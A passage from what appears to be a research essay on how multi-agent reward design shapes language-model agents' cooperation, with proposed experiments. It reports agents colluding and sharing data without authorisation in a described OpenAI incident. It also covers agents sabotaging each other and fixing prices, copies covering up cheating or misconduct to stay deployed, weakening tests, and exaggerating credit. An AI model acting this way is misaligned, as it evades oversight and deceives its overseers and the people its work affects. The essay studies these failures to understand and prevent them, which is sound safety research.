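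Local rewards alone don't explain this failure. Every agent's reward included the collective reward from the start, and dropping a used key carried no penalty, so the agents had an incentive to share. Removing the collective reward would have removed that incentive. The agents failed to connect dropping the key with a reward that came much later, and only if the partner used the key. They were also small networks that learned from scratch. A language model told in its brief to "leave the key for your colleague" would start with the knowledge these agents couldn't discover. The result applies better to shared resources that nobody thought to mention in a brief.

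### Nearly aligned agents and a terrible outcome

In the key task, each agent benefits from sharing. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which agents care almost entirely about the common result, yet rational play still makes that result very bad.

Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is

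q + ε × b

where b is 1 for the agent with the lower quality, 0 for the one with the higher quality, and ½ for both if they choose the same. Conitzer and Oesterheld set ε to 4.

If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, while the other falls to 6. The other agent then does best by going to 5, and the undercutting continues. Each undercut by one level lowers quality by 1 and raises the bonus by 2. The process stops only when both agents choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the game's only equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that standard learning algorithms that use only the agent's own payoff would end there.

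Undercutting raises an agent's reward when half of the bonus ε exceeds one step of quality. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but the bonus can be arbitrarily small, and the local reward almost perfectly aligned, if the quality levels are close enough together. With steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 is enough, because undercutting loses 0.01 in quality and gains 0.05 from the bonus. With whole-number steps and a bonus of 1, undercutting lowers an agent's reward, so two agents that both choose 7 have no reason to change.

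For instances that a developer trains together, whether the argument applies depends on the reward. Under a fully shared reward, there is no bonus to compete for, and both agents do best at 7. A plain subtask check doesn't create the game either, because an agent gets the same reward for passing its own tests whatever the other agent does. The problem arises when a reward combines the team's result with a comparison between its members. Suppose a developer rewards two workers with the team's score, plus a bonus for whichever used fewer tokens. Each worker then gains by being slightly less careful than the other. Winner-take-all rewards create a similar rivalry, except that the workers compete to be selected.

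Two copies of a model that share weights can still learn to undercut each other, even though this hurts them both, because each copy's update uses only that copy's reward. When one copy drops from 7 to 6, its reward rises by 1 and its partner's falls by 3, but the update for the drop includes only the +1. If each copy were trained on the sum of the two rewards, the same drop would count as −2.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) trained models against copies of themselves on a game about dividing ten coins. In each round, one player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and the roles vary. With individual rewards, the players told each other honestly who valued the coins more, but then both claimed all ten. The coins were therefore split evenly, for an average of (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 per player. When each player instead received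 the sum of both rewards, the average was 49.9 per player, out of a maximum of 50. Training on individual rewards removed the human norms of cooperation that the starting models had learned.

Adding rules around a game can help players cooperate even if the game's own payoffs don't change. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four such dilemmas, including a version of Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Without added rules, the models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 80% when they could agree on binding payments to each other, and about 70% when they could let a mediator choose for them. An orchestrator that sets a quality standard in each worker's brief resembles the mediator, but it still needs a way to check that the workers comply.

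### Where local scores did track the system

Local rewards have also worked well in some studies. Chen, Lin and colleagues' rewards for informative messages worked better than training on the team outcome, even though the agents had to work together. In a foraging game, *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) found that agents with local rewards consistently outperformed agents with a global one, most clearly where the global reward was rare. But when a winner-take-all rule made the agents compete, those with local rewards failed to learn in two of three scenarios.

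SPO, a baseline in Wang and colleagues' study of prompt optimisation, improves each agent's prompt by judging that agent's output in isolation. Across two team structures and six benchmarks, SPO raised the team's score in 8 of 12 cases and lowered it in the other 4. MASPO, which also counts the effect on the next agents and on the final answer, averaged 2 to 4 points more than SPO. Local judging was a fair guide in these teams, but it was wrong too often for a developer to rely on it unchecked.

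*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the mixed results. It distinguishes tasks whose total reward is an average of independent subtask rewards from tasks where the value of one part depends on the parts before it. When the subtasks are independent, any gain in a local score raises the total reward, and the hardest subtask largely determines how much data the team needs. When the parts depend on each other, their difficulties add up and the advantage of splitting the task shrinks. A report with ten separate sections is close to the independent case, but the drug question isn't, because its answer depends on how the three figures compare.

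### A test for a given system

A developer can check a local reward before training on it. Agogino and Tumer define the degree of factoredness as

(pairs in which the local reward and the system's score move the same way) / (all pairs)

where the two situations in a pair differ only in what one agent did. In their changing environment, sampling this and the reward's learnability let them choose a good reward about a hundred times faster than running full training for each candidate. For a team of language models, the developer can measure ranking accuracy by rerunning the team from pairs of outputs, as Wu, Sarthi and colleagues did for Optimas. Recording how far apart the two outputs score, both locally and for the system, would also expose rewards that rank outputs correctly but exaggerate the stakes.

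A good result at this stage is necessary but not enough, because the untrained model hasn't yet found the outputs that exploit the judge. The deciding test is to train two copies of the same team with equal compute, one on local rewards and one on the shared reward, and compare them on new tasks using a final check not used in training. Telling a 65% success rate from 60% at two standard errors takes about 750 attempts per version. Each version also needs several training runs to rule out a lucky run. Most of the systems that score workers separately, including MAPPA, lack this comparison.

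If the local scores rise and the system's score doesn't, further checks can find the reason:

| Suspected cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Badly chosen subtask | Give the orchestrator perfect answers to the subtask and see whether the team improves |
| Parts that don't fit | Run the same tests on each part alone and on the combination |
| Judge exploited | Compare the judge's scores with an independent measure of quality |
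| Stale reward | Score the same outputs again with the current team |
| Shared resource used up | Fix each worker's allowance and see whether the team recovers |

Testing whether higher local scores mean a better system requires tasks in which the subagents' work can conflict. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) sorts pairs of coding requests into those that don't interact, those that must agree on a shared interface, and those that call for conflicting changes to the same code. A developer who tests only pairs that don't interact will find that local scores work well, even if they work poorly for the other two kinds.

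Comparing parts with the whole can also mislead if they face different tests. Xia and colleagues at first tested each change only on its own task's tests, but tested the combination on both tasks' tests. Some changes broke the other task's tests on their own, but this showed up only in the combined run, where it looked like a clash between two good changes. After they ran every test in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to the test files, nearly all the apparent clashes among the accepted Django changes disappeared.

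## Does the scope of the reward change what an instance pursues?

Comparing system scores isn't enough to determine what the trained instances have learned to pursue. An instance rewarded for its team's result might learn to serve its group in general, even in settings where each instance is scored separately. A developer could try to prevent this by rewarding each instance separately, but that may change little if the habit of serving a group comes from something other than the team reward.

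*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI incident helped one another at a risk to their own scores. The agents had separate evaluation tasks, so one agent's success added nothing to another's score.

### Five agents and one total

One hypothesis is that this behaviour comes from cooperative training on summed rewards. Suppose a developer trains five agents, each with its own problem, and rewards every agent with the total number of problems the group solves. If three agents succeed, all five receive a reward of 3, including the two that failed.

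Suppose five agents each solve their own problem 20% of the time when working alone, for an expected total of 5 × 0.2 = 1 solved problem. If one agent abandons its problem and tries out approaches for the other four, their success rate rises to 40% and the expected total rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. In the table, an agent's contribution is the total minus the 0.8 that the other four would score without it.

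| Reward to the helper | Works on its own problem | Gives it up to help | Gain from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's total | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Own score only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

An agent that works only on its own problem earns 0.2 under both the contribution reward and the individual reward. The two rewards differ only once an agent has a chance to help.

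If n agents each succeed with probability p alone and q with help, giving up one attempt raises the total when

(n − 1) × q > n × p

With five agents, q has to exceed 1.25 × p for the help to make up for the helper's lost attempt. At p = 0.2, the help has to lift the others above 25%. If p is 0.8 or more, no amount of help is enough, because q can't exceed 1. Summed rewards should therefore teach agents to give up their own attempts to help others mainly on hard tasks. In a group of 100 that can all use the same finding, lifting the others from 20% to just over 20.2% would be enough.

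Jha and colleagues chose a different shared reward for their number task and maze search. It depends on whether at least one agent succeeds, partly because a total would favour larger teams simply for their size. This reward can favour sacrifice too. In the example, if the attempts are independent, one agent giving up its attempt to help the others raises the chance of at least one success from 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% to 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%.

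The hypothesis also has to explain why agents would sacrifice their own scores when they don't share a reward. One proposed explanation is habit. A model that learned to help when helping raised its reward may keep helping when it no longer does, much as an animal may have instincts that no longer suit its surroundings.

The hypothesis also requires each agent to have had its own score to give up during training. An ordinary subagent only returns a report, so training it on the orchestrator's result might teach it to be expendable but would give it no practice in giving up a score. The hypothesis therefore fits most orchestrated systems in use less well than it fits teams whose members each submit an answer.

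Existing experiments give mixed support to the idea that a shared reward reliably produces general generosity. Jha and colleagues trained agents in teams of four, and the agents kept their advantage over the controls in larger teams, so learned cooperation can carry over to a new group size. However, those larger teams still had a common goal. Zarov and colleagues' public goods game is a closer test of the idea, and Avalon-M1 contributed unevenly in it, which counts against the idea.

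In an OpenAI experiment, Baker (2020), *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents with randomised and uncertain social preferences, which set how much they cared about one another. The agents developed reciprocity, reputations and teams in social dilemmas where selfish agents typically fail. But reciprocity means helping those who help in return, which is a weaker habit than giving up one's own score and getting nothing back.

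### OpenAI's statement on generalisation

OpenAI's explanation of the incident partly supports the hypothesis. OpenAI trains its frontier models with a tool that lets them launch subagents and exchange messages with them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rare cases in training where agents without this tool found other ways to collaborate, and adds, "We believe that this behavior started due to generalization from multi-agent training."

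In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that training then reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI's statement is about collaboration, which doesn't have to involve sacrifice, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it divided the reward among the agents. It has used team rewards before, including for its Dota 2 agents, but that is only circumstantial evidence about how it rewarded a language model trained years later.

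Separate rewards could also have reinforced some of this collaboration. OpenAI gives a made-up but representative message in which an agent offers the answer to one test question in exchange for the answer to another. Swapping answers can raise both agents' scores, so training each agent on its own score would favour swapping, but it would not favour help that lowers the helper's score.

### Following instructions instead

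Alternatively, the agents may have been following instructions they found in their environment. Carrying out a brief usually serves the orchestrator's goal, so a subagent can learn to follow briefs without working out how its part contributes to that goal. In an unfamiliar setting, a message from another agent may look enough like a brief that the subagent obeys it too, even if doing so ruins its own score. Similarly, ants follow chemical trails without grasping what the colony needs, and parasites can exploit this.

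This can happen even if no reward sums the scores of several agents. The explanation assumes that some subagents were trained on the orchestrator's result, so it wouldn't apply to Kimi K2.5's frozen subagents. But training on a plain subtask check could produce the same obedience, because the brief defines what the subagent has to do to pass. If this explanation is right, a narrower reward might not fix the problem and might even make it worse.

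OpenAI's findings also fit this account. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the patterns behind the incident, and it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than if agents had learned such coordination as a general strategy for getting tasks done.

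The two explanations make different predictions. If cooperative training is the cause, sacrifice should depend on the agent's own estimate of how much the group will gain. Agents should sometimes volunteer and should refuse pointless requests. If instruction following is the cause, sacrifice should depend on requests and pressure from other agents, whether or not the group gains. The incident included both patterns. Some agents acted on requests, while others volunteered and gave altruistic reasons.

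Some of the helpers also had little reward to lose. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent that expects to score 0 whatever it does loses no reward by helping. In the five-agent example, its loss under the individual reward would be 0 instead of 0.2, so training on separate scores wouldn't discourage it from helping.

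*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, an online essay, proposed that even selfish agents might behave this way. Suppose the five agents draw lots to decide who gives up its problem. Each has a 4/5 chance of benefiting, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, compared with 0.2 if everyone works alone. All five would agree to the draw beforehand, but the loser would then do better by backing out. The essay argued that training would reinforce agents that keep their commitments. Its author largely withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that many common training methods favour whatever action brings the agent the most reward, given what the others do.

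### Anthropic's agents as a comparison

Some supporters of the cooperative-training hypothesis point out that Anthropic's models cooperate less smoothly. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered their rewards.

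Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. If that is right, something in OpenAI's training or test conditions must have encouraged its agents to work together. But the comparison is not a controlled test of reward scope, because the companies' models differ in their data and training, and the tasks differed too. Anthropic gave the rewriting agents incompatible goals, whereas many of OpenAI's agents faced similar problems and could use one another's findings. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute also saw instances of Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs, though this seems less serious.

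Anthropic's agents did cooperate when their separate goals favoured it. In a simulated market of three to eight sellers, each agent was instructed to maximise its own profit, which gave the sellers a reason to collude against their customers. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no direct channel.

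In several rewriting runs, instances of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losers then gave up their own assignments and let the winner take over. They did this under a rule the instances had negotiated themselves, without being told to by an orchestrator. The instances' goals came from their prompts, so these runs don't show how separate training rewards would have shaped those goals.

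Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training on individual rewards made their models opportunistic, while Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how agents influence one another's learning, taught them to cooperate. The cooperative models earned higher collective payoffs and still resisted exploitation by greedy players. The training method therefore affects what an instance learns, as does whose score is rewarded.

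### Models that pursue reward or selection

Reward scope has its most direct effect on a model that pursues reward itself. For such a model, Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode can span several instances. Avalon-M1's shared reward puts everything the CEO and the specialists do in one episode, while a subtask-only reward makes each specialist's work a separate episode.

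Suppose a specialist notices that a colleague cheated to pass the final test. Under the shared reward, a specialist that cares only about reward in the current episode has a reason to keep quiet, because the cheating raises its own reward. A subtask reward removes that reason, and if reporting earns a reward, the specialist should report. A copy of the model can then be a more reliable monitor, as long as its reward depends only on how well it monitors.

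Smaller assignments also give an instance fewer actions in which to do something drastic. Redwood Research contrasts an agent that has to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with many agents that each improve one small part of the research on a limited budget. It expects the smaller tasks to be safer when models are reward-seeking, but it also expects the agents to collaborate less well.

Contribution rewards can remove this protection. Redwood Research warns that if training uses an unbiased estimate of how much each action contributes to a whole deployment's success, the model might treat the deployment as one episode. In the five-agent example, too, the contribution reward favours helping as strongly as the total does. If a judge estimates the contributions, agents also have a reason to exaggerate their part in the work or, as Anderson suggests, to obscure it so that others can't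 claim the credit.

An instance given a narrow reward may still pursue a broader aim. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a model might seek reward for every instance that shares its weights, because much of the text it learned from refers to an AI by a single name and developers often train all instances to have the same character. With separate subtask rewards, an instance loses reward by helping another copy, so training could remove this wider concern. But this works only if copies have opportunities to help each other during training. If each copy trains alone, a model that seeks reward for all copies may behave just like one whose instances each seek only their own, so training can't favor one over the other.

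Even when the copies meet, the model might keep its wider aim and learn not to act on it during training. The essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeking model would care only about the current episode. It gives 20% to a wider aim that the model does nothing to protect from training, and 25% to one that it does protect. These personal estimates apply only if the model pursues reward.

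A model that pursues selection itself would give up reward to remain in use. Developers normally deploy or withdraw all copies of a model together, so the copies share an interest in staying deployed, however the developer divides rewards among them. One copy might hide another's misconduct to keep the model from being withdrawn. Choosing between checkpoints by team score, which is one way outcomes feed back into selection, would favor the success of such a model's copies as a group.

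Redwood Research also doubts that selfishness would hold back very capable reward-seekers. Another agent could get their help by promising future reward, and separate instances could work together if they all expected to benefit.

### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers could train three versions of one base model in the same harness, the software that runs the agents and passes their messages. One version would learn from the shared reward, one from a contribution signal and one from subtask checks alone. Researchers would then give all three the same tests of self-sacrifice, acting outside the assignment and reporting to humans.

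Parts of this experiment have already been done. Jha and colleagues compared team and individual rewards with the same model and tools, and Chen and colleagues used the same training procedure for their information rewards and the team-outcome reward. Both measured task performance. Zarov and colleagues measured reporting to people outside the team and found that it declined in two of three scenarios. However, they trained with only one kind of reward.

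The base model should have no earlier multi-agent training, since cooperative habits it learned there could hide the effect of the new rewards. The same frozen orchestrator should write the briefs for every version, so that the team's outcome can't influence the subagents through the briefs. Training another version alone would help separate the effect of sharing a reward from the effect of working with other agents.

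Since the shared reward and the contribution signal produce the same average update, the versions trained on them should learn similar aims, though perhaps at different speeds. Comparing the two versions at the same team success rate, as well as after the same amount of training, would help avoid mistaking a difference in learning speed for a difference in aims.

For the self-sacrifice test, each agent should have its own score, know that nobody shares it, and have a good chance of succeeding alone. The test can then separate requests from benefits:

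| Situation | If cooperative training causes sacrifice | If instruction following causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping would benefit the group, but nobody asks | The shared and contribution versions help more than the subtask-only version | No version helps much |
| Another agent asks, but helping would benefit nobody | No version helps much | All three versions comply |

Both mechanisms may operate at once, in which case the results would show how much each one matters.

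The test of acts outside the assignment could reuse the earlier case of a colleague's files. In some trials the files would contain a real fault that the worker could repair, and in others a test that it could weaken. Both edits would raise the measured team score by the same amount. A worker that makes only the repair has learned something more specific than raising the score, while one that makes neither edit may have learned only to stay within its assignment.

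Detecting small differences would require many trials. Telling a 10% rate of sacrifice from a 5% rate at two standard errors takes about 220 trials per version. Zarov and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, which is enough to detect a gap of about 26 percentage points when the rates are near 50%. Each version would also need several training runs.

If reporting declines more under the shared and contribution rewards than under subtask checks in the reporting test, that would suggest that rewarding the team's outcome discourages reporting. If it declines by a similar amount under all three, that would point to a shared cause, such as the lack of any reward for reporting. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding external reports. Adding that reward to all three versions would test whether it restores reporting regardless of how the developer divides the rest of the reward.
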